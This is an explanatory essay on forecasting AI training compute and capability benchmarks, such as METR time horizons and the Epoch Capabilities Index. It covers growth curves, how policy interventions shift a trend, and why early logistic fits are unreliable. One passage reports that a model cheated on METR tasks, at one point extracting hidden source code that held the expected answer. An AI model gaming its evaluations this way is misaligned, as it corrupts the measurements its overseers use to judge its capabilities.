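# Forecasting AI compute and capability trends through policy and industry interventions with growth curves

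## The trends, the curves and what an intervention changes

A growth curve is an equation for how a quantity rises over time. The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst devised the S-shaped logistic curve between 1838 and 1847 to describe populations that grow fast at first and then run short of resources. Forecasters now fit growth curves to the amount of computation used to train AI models and to scores for what those models can do. Both have risen steadily, but extending the trends in a straight line becomes less reliable when there is an intervention. An intervention is a decision by a government or company that could change the trend, such as an export control on chips, a limit on training compute or a pause in training.

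A forecaster might have a series that doubled every few months for two years before an intervention took effect, and perhaps three data points from after the change. A regulator or an investor wants to know where the series will stand two years from now. The answer depends on which curve the series was following before the intervention and which part of that curve the intervention alters.

People in the industry already argue about pace in these terms. In December 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on what AI legislation should contain. The blogger thezvi reported in *AI #197* that OpenAI had published the perplexity (roughly, how badly a model predicts text) of its base models over time and suggested it as a metric for pacing. Anyone who wants to pace a quantity must first pick a series and state its present rate.

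### Three series

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers often don't publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it from hardware, training time, model size or benchmark scores. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023), with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, and 5.0 × 10^26 for Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025). That is a 24-fold increase in 2.3 years, or about 3.9-fold a year. If the end point is instead GPT-5, at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP in August 2025, the increase is only 1.6-fold a year. A trend based on two points is unreliable, and this one depends on whose model counts as the frontier.

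METR, a Berkeley organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time. It gives models software tasks and estimates how long each one takes skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 (OpenAI, December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026). The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

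The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, boils many benchmarks down to one score per model. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who suppose that model m scores on benchmark b as follows:

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit places every model's capability on a common scale, so even models that never took the same test can be compared.

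Only differences on that scale are meaningful, since adding the same constant to every C and every D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. The scale is therefore fixed by defining Claude 3.5 Sonnet as 130 and GPT-5 as 150, according to Globaia, an outside site that charts the index. Globaia adds that Epoch's periodic refits can shift earlier scores by a few points. GPT-4 scores 125.8 and Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) scores 154.0. Epoch AI later estimated that the frontier, meaning the best score to date, had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. By late 2026 the top two models were Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. An ECI forecast predicts performance on benchmarks.

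### Exponential growth, and when to take logarithms

A quantity y grows exponentially when its increase per unit of time is proportional to its size:

y' = ry

The solution is y(t) = y₀e^(rt), where y₀ is the starting value and r is the growth rate. Taking logarithms gives ln y = ln y₀ + rt, a straight line with slope r. So a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis means exponential growth, and a forecaster can estimate r with ordinary linear regression. The doubling time is ln 2 / r. For a doubling time of four months, r is 0.173 per month, and the quantity multiplies by eight every year.

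Three of METR's values, as tabulated by Epoch, show the effect of taking logarithms. They come from an earlier edition than Lee's and differ a little. GPT-4 has a horizon of 5.4 minutes, o1 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, of 289. The second jump is about seven times as large as the first in minutes, but the two are about equal in logarithms because each multiplies the horizon by 7.3 or 7.4. The first took 21 months and the second 11, so the doubling time fell from 7.4 months to 3.9. This calculation uses only three points, but it agrees with a finding by METR's researchers, cited by Ho and colleagues, that the doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four during 2024.

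Logarithms also make the trend's slope insensitive to errors that raise or lower every horizon by the same factor, because such errors only move the whole line up or down. In a re-analysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a plausible systematic error in the human completion times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. Equal steps on the log scale may not be equally hard, though, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that they were not between 2 and 30 minutes.

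The ECI needs no logarithm because it already behaves like one. Ho and colleagues matched their capability scores against METR's horizons and found that the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly in a straight line with C (R² = 0.85):

time horizon = exp(3.69 C − 4.58)

The result is in minutes. GPT-4's C of 1.60 gives 3.8 minutes and GPT-5's 2.65 gives 181 minutes, both close to the values Lee reports. Adding a fixed amount to C multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. If the ECI is a linear rescaling of C, 20 ECI points correspond to 0.84 units of C, and a rise of 14 points a year doubles the horizon every 3.8 months. Linear growth in the ECI and exponential growth in the time horizon therefore describe about the same trend. Ho and colleagues also found that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

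A more basic reason not to take the logarithm of the ECI is that its zero is arbitrary. A rise from 130 to 150 looks like growth of 15%, but if Epoch had placed the same two models at 30 and 50, it would look like 67%. Growth in the ECI is therefore meaningful in points per year but not as a percentage. Whether the ECI rises in a straight line is an empirical question, and Epoch notes that it did not test straight lines against a smooth exponential in its trend analysis.

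### The logistic curve and its early resemblance to the exponential

Logistic growth adds one factor to the exponential equation:

y' = ry(1 − y/K)

K is the ceiling. When y is tiny next to K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. As y approaches K the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. The solution is

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t_m)))

where t_m is the inflection point, the date at which absolute growth per unit of time is largest. At that date y equals K/2. Before it the curve gains more each month than the month before, and afterwards it gains less.

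The proportional growth rate at any moment is r(1 − y/K). At 5% of the ceiling, the series still grows at 95% of its unrestricted rate, r. If the doubling time is four months far below the ceiling, it is 4.2 months at this point. Nobody would notice that change in data like METR's, where the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes.

Yet the inflection point is close. On the logistic curve, the ratio of the part already covered to the part still to go, y/(K − y), grows exponentially at rate r throughout. The ratio is 1/19 at 5% of the ceiling and 1 at the inflection point, so it has to multiply by 19, which takes ln 19 / r = 2.94 / 0.173, or about 17 months. The table compares an exponential and a logistic curve with the same r, both at 5% of K today.

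| Months from today | Exponential (% of K) | Logistic (% of K) |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 20 | 17 |
| 12 | 40 | 30 |
| 17 | 95 | 50 |
| 24 | 320 | 77 |

The two curves never differ by more than 5% over the past year, but they differ by a factor of four two years ahead. A forecaster who has only the past year's data can fit either curve and cannot determine from the fit which one to believe.

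### What an intervention can change

An intervention can delay a growth curve, slow its growth rate or lower its ceiling. A delay moves the rest of the curve to the right without changing its shape. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed one possible delay in *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*, in the newsletter Transformer, the plan calls on the United States and China to negotiate a deal and pause the training of frontier models until alignment work has made enough progress. If growth then resumed at its old rate, the new line on a log chart would run parallel to the old one. Statisticians call this a level shift. For a series that doubles every four months, a six-month delay lowers every later value by a factor of 2.8. On the ECI, which rises 14 points a year, the same delay lowers every later value by 7 points.

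A lower growth rate produces a slope change, and the gap to the old trend keeps widening. Export controls would have this effect if they reduced the computing power a country's developers could add each year. In April 2026, Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* put the American lead over China at about tenfold in compute and seven months in capability. A gap at a single date could also result from a delay, so these figures are not enough to establish that the controls lowered the growth rate.

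A pause and a slower growth rate are easy to confuse in the first year. Suppose a series is at 1 today and doubles every four months. Without an intervention, it reaches 8 after one year and 64 after two. A six-month pause or a halved growth rate would each bring it to 2.8 after one year, but after two years the paused series reaches 23 and the slowed one reaches 8. A forecaster who has to commit at the end of the first year can't use the data to choose between 23 and 8, and has to base the choice on what the intervention does.

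A treaty that forbade any training run above 10^28 FLOP would set a lower ceiling. Grok 4's training run used 5% of that. The logistic curve may be the wrong tool for this case, because it assumes that growth slows in proportion to how near the series is to the ceiling, and developers under a legal limit have no obvious reason to slow down before they reach it. If training compute grew by a factor of 3.9 a year, they would reach the limit about 26 months after Grok 4 and stop there. A logistic curve with the same growth rate and ceiling would put them at half the limit on that date. The logistic curve better describes constraints that tighten as the series grows, such as scarce electricity or money.

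The same intervention can also affect another series differently. Suppose training compute hit a ceiling and stayed there. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would still add around 0.3 units of capability a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), compared with a recent total of 0.55. On that estimate, capability would keep growing, but more slowly.

Trends also change slope without any intervention. Epoch's best fit to the ECI breaks on 8 April 2024, when the slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, though no government or company had set out to change the pace. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Ho and colleagues calculate that a straight line drawn in September 2024 would have been slightly too low over the following year.

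A more recent bend may come from inside the laboratories. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that helps to build better AI) reports that METR ruled out additional computing power as the explanation and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so outsiders have to take that figure largely on trust. The shape of the change depends on which models one plots. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that with public models alone, one could argue for a level shift, meaning a single step up at Anthropic's Mythos and an unchanged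 rate otherwise. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out and point to a slope change.

Forecasters can usually learn an intervention's date and text before its effects appear in the data, whereas a technical change tends to show up only afterwards, as an unexplained break in the trend. The effects of the two can also cancel out. If a policy halves the growth rate in the same quarter that a new training method doubles it, the series continues on its previous trend, and a curve fitted to that series alone will put the policy's effect at zero.

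## Choosing the series and the scale

A forecaster can also miss a policy's effect by watching a series the policy has not affected yet. An export control cuts chip deliveries at once, but the chips a country already owns keep running, so its total computing power falls behind more gradually. The effect reaches training compute when developers start their next large runs, and measured capability when they release the resulting models.

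Suppose a country's deliveries in a year equal its existing stock of chips, and a control halves them. Deliveries are down by 50% in the first month, but after a year the stock is only 25% smaller than it would have been, at 1.5 times its starting size instead of twice. If the largest training run shrinks by the same 25%, capability is only slightly lower, because it rises with the logarithm of compute. In Ho and colleagues' central estimates, compute contributes about 0.25 of the 0.55 capability units gained each year. If compute would otherwise grow 3.9-fold a year, the shortfall lowers capability by a little over 1 ECI point, or about a month of progress.

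That small effect also arrives late. If installing the chips takes three months, training four and testing two (all assumptions), the first affected model appears nine months after the first missing delivery. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluating a model typically takes at least one to two weeks, and publication can take much longer. For example, Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, and METR added it to the chart on 3 February 2026. A forecaster should probably allow about a year between a change in chip deliveries and the first sign of it in capability scores.

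A training pause stops training compute on the day it begins but does not affect chip deliveries. Capability may still rise for months as developers release models they had already trained. If developers instead keep training but withhold a finished model, the capability of the best public model stays flat.

### When the instrument levels off

A score between 0 and 100% has to flatten near the top, however fast the models improve. In the equation behind the ECI, if the benchmark's slope α is 1 and capability starts two units below the benchmark's difficulty and rises by one unit every six months, the scores are 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98%. The half-yearly gain falls from a peak of 23 percentage points to 3, even though capability keeps rising at the same rate. A logistic curve fits these scores perfectly, with a ceiling of 100% and an inflection point on the date when capability equals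 the benchmark's difficulty. The ceiling and the inflection point both depend on the test, and a harder test would have put the inflection point later.

The forecaster can undo the flattening by converting each score to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. This puts the seven scores back on a straight line. It works less well near the top, because faulty questions can keep scores below 100%, as Ho and colleagues note. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and these errors make the logit level off at about 2.9.

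METR's time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but its task suite limits how long a horizon METR can measure reliably. In January 2026 METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by February METR (2026) considered the expanded suite nearly saturated. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks run 16 hours or longer. None runs longer than 30 hours. METR therefore labels values above 16 hours unreliable, and gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, a horizon of "at least 16 hours". Plotting that value as 16, and doing the same for later models, would create a false plateau caused by the task suite. Statisticians call such values censored. The fitted curve should be required to lie at or above 16 hours on that date, with no penalty for lying far above it.

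When a model's horizon is near the limit of what the task suite can measure, the scoring rules affect the estimate as much as the model does. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), because it left several informative long tasks without any data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

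Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of 12 hours in February. A four-month doubling time would have predicted about 26 hours for June. Depending on how cheating is treated, the June result suggests a stall, a doubling time of under two months, or one of about a month. The intervals around the 11.3-hour and 71-hour estimates both contain 26 hours, and METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Partly because of the long-term trend, METR judged that the June model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, so a forecaster can't use that judgement as fresh evidence for the trend.

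METR has since published new values in a November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites reporting by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A working week is well past the old limit of 16 hours. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

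Adding Astra's value of one working week to the older values would mix results from two instruments. In January, METR avoided this by re-estimating the values for 14 models on its revised suite. To join the old series to the new one, a forecaster needs a set of models with values on both.

### Revisions and missing figures

METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and finding the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Until March 2026, the calculation mistakenly penalized steep curves. This made the fitted curves flatter, so strong models' curves crossed 50% at longer task lengths. METR (2026) corrected the mistake, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less.

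A series that rises eightfold in a year doubles every four months. If a correction lowers only the last value by 20%, the rise becomes 6.4-fold and the doubling time 4.5 months. Mixing editions of the data is worse, because a forecaster who takes values before an intervention from the old table and values after it from the new one can introduce a 20% drop that looks like a 1.3-month pause in growth.

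Errors in task times hardly affect the doubling time if they multiply every horizon by the same factor, but many of METR's remaining uncertainties fall mainly on the newest models. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, changes most horizons by 5 to 10% but cuts that of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7. A rough correction for noise in the task lengths cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and makes little difference to models before Opus 4.5. METR stresses that this correction is uncertain, but it would remove 2.6 months of progress from the end of a trend that doubles every four months. METR also acknowledges that most of its longer tasks have no human baseline, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

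Opus 4.6 also shows that the fit can behave oddly. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, which improved the model's results, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's actual failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and moved its crossing point to longer tasks.

ECI scores also change, because each refit estimates all models and benchmarks jointly. If new benchmark results widened the gap between the scale's two reference models from 0.84 capability units to 0.88, the 20 points between them would cover more capability, and a trend of 14 points a year would become 13.4 without any change in the pace of AI progress. A forecaster should save a dated copy of the whole table and, when updating, replace all of it at once.

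Training compute estimates have wider errors. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 spans a factor of 5.4, or about 15 months of growth at 3.9-fold a year, so the effect of a six-month pause would be smaller than the uncertainty. If developers stop disclosing their largest runs and outsiders can't estimate them, those runs drop out of the series and growth appears to level off. When outsiders estimate compute from benchmark scores, using those estimates to predict capability is circular, because capability is also measured by benchmark scores.

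### Which models to plot, and when to date them

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepares each series in four ways. The first keeps only models that beat every earlier release. Another keeps all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it can't be used to study Chinese developers under export controls. The other two give a value for every day, either by carrying the best score forward or by drawing a straight line from one record to the next.

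Suppose developers normally set a record every three months, each 3.5 ECI points above the last. If they pause for six months just after reaching 160, the next record, 163.5, comes nine months after the previous one.

| Data points | During the gap | After the next record |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models | No new points | Two points, nine months apart |
| All named releases | Only models at or below 160, if any | The new record joins them |
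| Daily best, carried forward | A flat line at 160 | A jump to 163.5 |
| Daily best, interpolated | No values yet | A steady rise of 4.7 points a year |

Interpolation makes a stop and restart look like a period of slower growth. It also uses the next record to fill in the days before it, so a backtest that includes those days relies on information no forecaster had at the time.

Carrying the best score forward makes more frequent releases look like faster progress. The public frontier is on average three months behind a steady underlying trend when releases come every six months, but only one month behind when they come every two. Moving from six-month to two-month releases therefore adds 2.3 ECI points to the average level, although the models improve at the same pace. Daily values also overstate the amount of data, because a flat stretch of 90 days is still one model. Epoch allows for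 this by removing whole blocks of days when it tests how stable its results are.

Epoch's main conclusions held under all four ways of preparing the data, but they were about an acceleration. A pause is a harder test because it changes the release schedule.

Release dates add another distortion. A constant delay between training and release shifts the trend later without changing its slope. But if longer safety testing increases the delay from three months to six, a year's worth of trained models comes out over 15 months, and the measured trend falls from 14 points a year to 11.2 even though the frontier inside the companies has not slowed. Including unreleased models can raise the estimate. thezvi reports that adding Anthropic's raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. Outsiders can seldom make this adjustment.

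### Fitting raw values or logarithms

Least squares chooses the curve that minimises the sum of squared errors, so the choice of scale affects how much each error counts. A 20% miss is 0.8 minutes on a 4-minute horizon and 144 minutes on a 12-hour horizon, and after squaring, the second miss counts 32,400 times as much. A curve fitted to raw minutes will therefore pass close to the horizons of the last few models, which are also the least certain in METR's data, and the earlier models will barely affect the fit.

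On a log scale, both misses count equally. This suits errors that are roughly proportional to the value, and METR's intervals have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, or a factor of 4 from end to end. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13. Weighting each point by the inverse of its variance would give that model a little under a third of the weight of a typical one. The latest point would still have some extra influence on the slope because it is at the end of the line, so it is worth refitting the line without that point.

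### What remains without a natural unit

Logarithms make the errors comparable, but equal steps on the chart may not be equal gains in capability, because no measure of AI capability has a natural unit. The spacing of ECI scores depends on the S-shaped function that Ho and colleagues assumed. Another function could keep the models in nearly the same order but stretch some of the gaps between them. Hours measure how long tasks take people, not how hard they are for AI, though they look like a more natural unit. Fithian calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the progress from GPT-4 to o1 was in the easier range, so a scale based on difficulty would show less progress in that period and a sharper acceleration afterward.

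The ECI and the time horizon both accelerated, but this doesn't establish that AI capabilities accelerated in general, because both measures use similar curves and rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, although the data included only about a year from before reasoning models.

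If a pause makes the first model that matches some reference model arrive six months later, the delay is six months on every scale that keeps the models in the same order. A sudden kink also remains after a smooth change of scale. If f is the new scale, the slope of f(y) is f'(y) times the slope of y, and f'(y) is the same immediately before and after the kink, so the ratio of the two slopes stays the same. But a forecaster can create or remove gradual curvature by choosing f. Even a kink is suspect if it falls where a test switches from one set of tasks to another.

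A forecaster can also predict a quantity with its own unit, such as the date of the first 80% score on a fixed benchmark. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such scores often don't predict useful work, and that the length of real tasks AI completes inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest.

Before accepting a series, a forecaster should be able to answer yes to these questions:

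- Will the intervention reach this series before the forecast date, after allowing for the lag?
- Does the test still have enough hard tasks above the latest value?
- Do all the values come from the same edition, with the same scoring rules?
- Does the bend remain after leaving out the newest model, choosing the data points differently and allowing for release delays?
- Do the scale and the weights match the size of the errors?
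- Can the forecast take the form of a date or a score that someone will publish?

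## Fitting a logistic curve before growth has levelled off

Software can fit a logistic curve to almost any rising series and estimate a growth rate, a ceiling and an inflection point. The curve often passes very close to the data, but before the series has levelled off, only the growth rate deserves much trust. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why. It reports that sigmoids, the S-shaped curves of which the logistic is the best known, often fit completed histories well but forecast poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it.

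If the total amount of oil extracted follows an S-curve, for example, yearly production peaks at the inflection point. In 1956, M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Despite having plenty of data about a resource that is certainly finite, forecasters have since repeatedly announced an imminent peak while production kept rising.

### What the early data contain

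Sandberg and colleagues write the growth equation in a more general form than Verhulst's:

y' = r H(y) y

H(y) is a damping factor that falls from 1 when y is tiny to 0 at the ceiling, K. On a logistic curve, H is 1 − y/K, which falls in a straight line as y grows. To find the ceiling, a forecaster has to know where H reaches zero, but early data only cover the range where H is still close to 1.

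H could instead stay at 1 until y reaches half the ceiling K and then fall linearly to 0, so that H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/K). Growth is then exponential up to K/2. Sandberg and colleagues plot four such curves, with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. Below 0.25 all four curves are identical, so a forecaster could not tell them apart even with infinitely many perfect measurements from that range.

In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*, Sharp, Browning and colleagues (2022) distinguish structural from practical identifiability. A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited, noise-free data would determine it, and practically identifiable if the available data determine it precisely enough. The ceiling in the example above is not structurally identifiable from any data below K/2, so more measurements from that range would not help to estimate it.

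The ceiling of a true logistic curve passes the structural test, because three exact values determine all three parameters. Take three equally spaced values and call their reciprocals u₁, u₂ and u₃. Then

1/K = (u₁u₃ − u₂²) / (u₁ + u₃ − 2u₂)

Consider a logistic series with a ceiling of 100 that doubles every four months when it is far below that ceiling. It stands at 5 today, stood at 1.83 six months ago and at 0.65 a year ago. The formula, applied to the unrounded values, returns a ceiling of exactly 100. But the series multiplied by 2.80 in the first half-year and by 2.74 in the second, and this difference of 2% is the only trace of the ceiling in the data. A small error in the latest value swamps it:

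| Error in the latest value | Fitted ceiling (true value 100) |
|---|---|
| +3% | None, because growth appears to accelerate |
| +2% | 1,800 |
| 0 | 100 |
| −2% | 51 |
| −5% | 29 |
| −20% | 8 |

METR's correction of March 2026 alone moved some recent horizons by up to 20%.

Sharp and colleagues note that more or better data can fix a practical failure, but here collecting enough data would take a very long time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often introduces an error of a factor of two in both directions. If every model's horizon carried an independent error of that size, a forecaster would need about 7,000 models at each of the three dates for a 2% difference to reach two standard errors. The real number would be smaller because some errors are common to all models and cancel out, but METR's original study had only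 12 frontier models from six years.

A close early fit also doesn't show that the process will stay logistic. Early data come only from a technology's first users, who may behave differently from later users. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a contagion in two groups, making up 10% and 90% of the population, which differed in immunity and incubation time. Two quite different settings produced the same case numbers for 18 days and then diverged sharply, so the best possible forecast before day 18 would have been the same for both.

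Sandberg and colleagues cite a calculation by Daly and co-workers in which early observations depend strongly on the growth rate and hardly at all on the ceiling. After the inflection point this reverses, so late data give a precise estimate of the ceiling but an imprecise one of the growth rate.

### A simulation, and two biases

To see how far off an early estimate would be, Sandberg and colleagues simulated a logistic curve with a growth rate of 1, a ceiling of 1 and an inflection point at time 0. They sampled it at five times, from −5 to −1, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first three true values are smaller than the noise's standard deviation, and the last is 27% of the ceiling. They then estimated the parameters by Bayesian updating, initially treating all growth rates from 0 to 4, ceilings from 0 to 2 and inflection points from −4 to 4 as equally likely.

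Over 500 repetitions, the mean estimate of the ceiling was 0.88, compared with a true value of 1. When the researchers supplied the true growth rate, the mean estimate was 1.04, so its error fell from 0.12 to 0.04.

This is weaker evidence that knowing r helps than it seems. The range from 0 to 2 averages 1, so a forecaster who ignored the data and guessed the average would have been exactly right, and the range may partly explain why the estimate of 1.04 was so accurate. The standard deviation was also larger with r known, at 0.19 against 0.14. If those figures describe the spread between repetitions, the typical error of a single estimate was about 0.18 with r unknown and 0.19 with r known, so knowing r reduced the bias but would not have helped someone with only one data set.

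Early fits tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. On a logistic curve these are the same error, since y equals half the ceiling, K/2, at the inflection point. The table above shows one way this error arises. If the latest value is 20% too low, the series appears to be at 4 and the fitted ceiling is 8. A logistic curve slows noticeably only when it is fairly near its inflection point, so any apparent slowdown leads the fit to place that point nearby. If the error goes the other way, the fit gives an enormous ceiling or none, and a forecaster may well discard it as a failure.

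If a forecaster knows only that the ceiling is above the current level, y, and therefore gives a ceiling above any higher level x a probability of y/x, the median ceiling is 2y. Twice the current level can then look like a sensible guess even without a slowdown. Sandberg and colleagues accept this logic but point out that an S-curve spends most of its history close to zero or close to its ceiling, so the current level is least likely to be at the halfway point.

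The bias also persists as data come in. When the researchers repeatedly refitted the curve during a simulated epidemic, each fit placed the inflection point near the date of the forecast, until the real one occurred at around day 20.

### Remedies and their limits

Sandberg and colleagues' simplest advice is to avoid forecasting with fitted sigmoids. They concede that this is impractical for businesses and governments, which have to act before the evidence is conclusive.

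Otherwise, the main remedy is information from outside the series. Knowing the growth rate, r, removed the bias in the simulation, but the rate has to be correct. METR's doubling time seems to have shortened during 2024, so a forecaster who had fixed r at its earlier value would have made a large error in every later estimate of the ceiling.

Knowing the ceiling independently would help more. One rule of thumb for epidemics is that forecasts become reliable once the series passes a third of its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues observe that the team that proposed this rule badly underestimated the ceilings, so a series could pass a third of the estimated ceiling long before it reached a third of the true one. The rule is safe only when something outside the data fixes the ceiling, as population size limits how many people a disease can infect.

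The time horizon has no such limit. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), notes that an AI that could complete any task that human experts can, however long it takes them, would have an infinite horizon. If developers ever build such an AI, the horizon will have to grow faster than exponentially before then.

If growth slows down in the mirror image of how it sped up, the ceiling K is twice the level at the inflection point, so a forecaster can estimate K once that point has passed. But the forecaster has to know that the process is symmetric, and data up to the inflection point can't establish that. Sandberg and colleagues show curves that coincide up to an inflection point at 0.5 and then approach ceilings ranging from 0.67 to 1.

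When the ceiling has to be estimated from the data alone, one suggestion is to treat an estimate made before the inflection point as a lower bound, because real ceilings have often turned out to be far more than twice the current level. This makes sense if the damping starts weak and strengthens steadily. If growth meets strong resistance almost at once, the estimate is an upper bound instead. A forecaster therefore needs some idea of the mechanism to know whether the estimate is too low or too high. The estimated inflection point is also a lower bound, but a forecaster can conclude from it only that the real one may still be ahead.

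Theodore Modis, who has written on the strengths and weaknesses of S-curves, proposed fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling. That usually means giving the most weight to the most recent points, which are also the least certain in METR's series. In the example above, a single value that was 3% too high removed the ceiling.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons

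In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve to METR's data and concluded that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Their paper, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The logistic curve's mean squared error on the same 15 models is 27 squared minutes, against 340 for METR's exponential, so their typical misses are 5 and 18 minutes. The version accepted as a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

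Sandberg and colleagues would expect an early fit to place the inflection point close to the present, whether or not growth was slowing. They also quote a warning from Meade and Islam (1998), who simulated series from known curves and found that closeness of fit was not enough to tell which curve had generated the data.

Ge and colleagues write that METR also fitted a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future. However, METR's appendix on alternative curves contains no fitted sigmoid or inflection date. It reports that a straight line and a hyperbola fit badly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes that the start of a logistic curve looks very much like an exponential, and that a plateau is "essentially impossible to predict" without evidence of levelling off. METR's researchers also expected curves with more parameters to overfit data from a dozen models.

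The disagreement is about whether the data already showed levelling off, and much of it comes from the scale on which errors are measured. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, which gives nearly all the weight to the last few models. METR fitted the logarithms instead. Suppose four models reach 90, 110, 140 and 160 minutes over seven months. In minutes the gains are roughly constant, as they are in the middle of an S-curve. With a seven-month doubling time the last model would have reached 180 minutes, so it is 11% short. On a log scale that shortfall is negligible next to an error of a factor of two, but in minutes it helps pull the fit towards an S-curve.

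The comparison of 27 with 340 has the same problem. METR's exponential was fitted to minimise errors on a logarithmic scale, but the comparison uses errors in minutes, which only the sigmoid was fitted to minimise. The sigmoid also has three parameters, while the exponential has two.

### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues don't rest their case on the single curve. They also propose a reason why growth might look exponential for years and then stop:

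horizon = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · ρ(t))

Here b is base ability, which comes from pre-training on large amounts of text and from other training that doesn't teach reasoning, and ρ is the added benefit of training a model to reason, which is zero for models that don't reason. Both follow S-curves between 0 and 1 over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The fitted curve for base ability has its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the curve for reasoning has its inflection point on 6 June 2026. On this account, base ability levelled off because further scaling became too expensive, and reasoning kept the overall trend going for a while.

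When two factors are multiplied, their proportional growth rates add, so the product can keep growing after one factor levels off if the other is still growing. Ge and colleagues prove a simplified version of this for a product of k S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before any of the curves levels off, the product grows exponentially at k times the rate of a single curve. Its growth rate then declines as the curves flatten one after another, and growth stops once the last has flattened.

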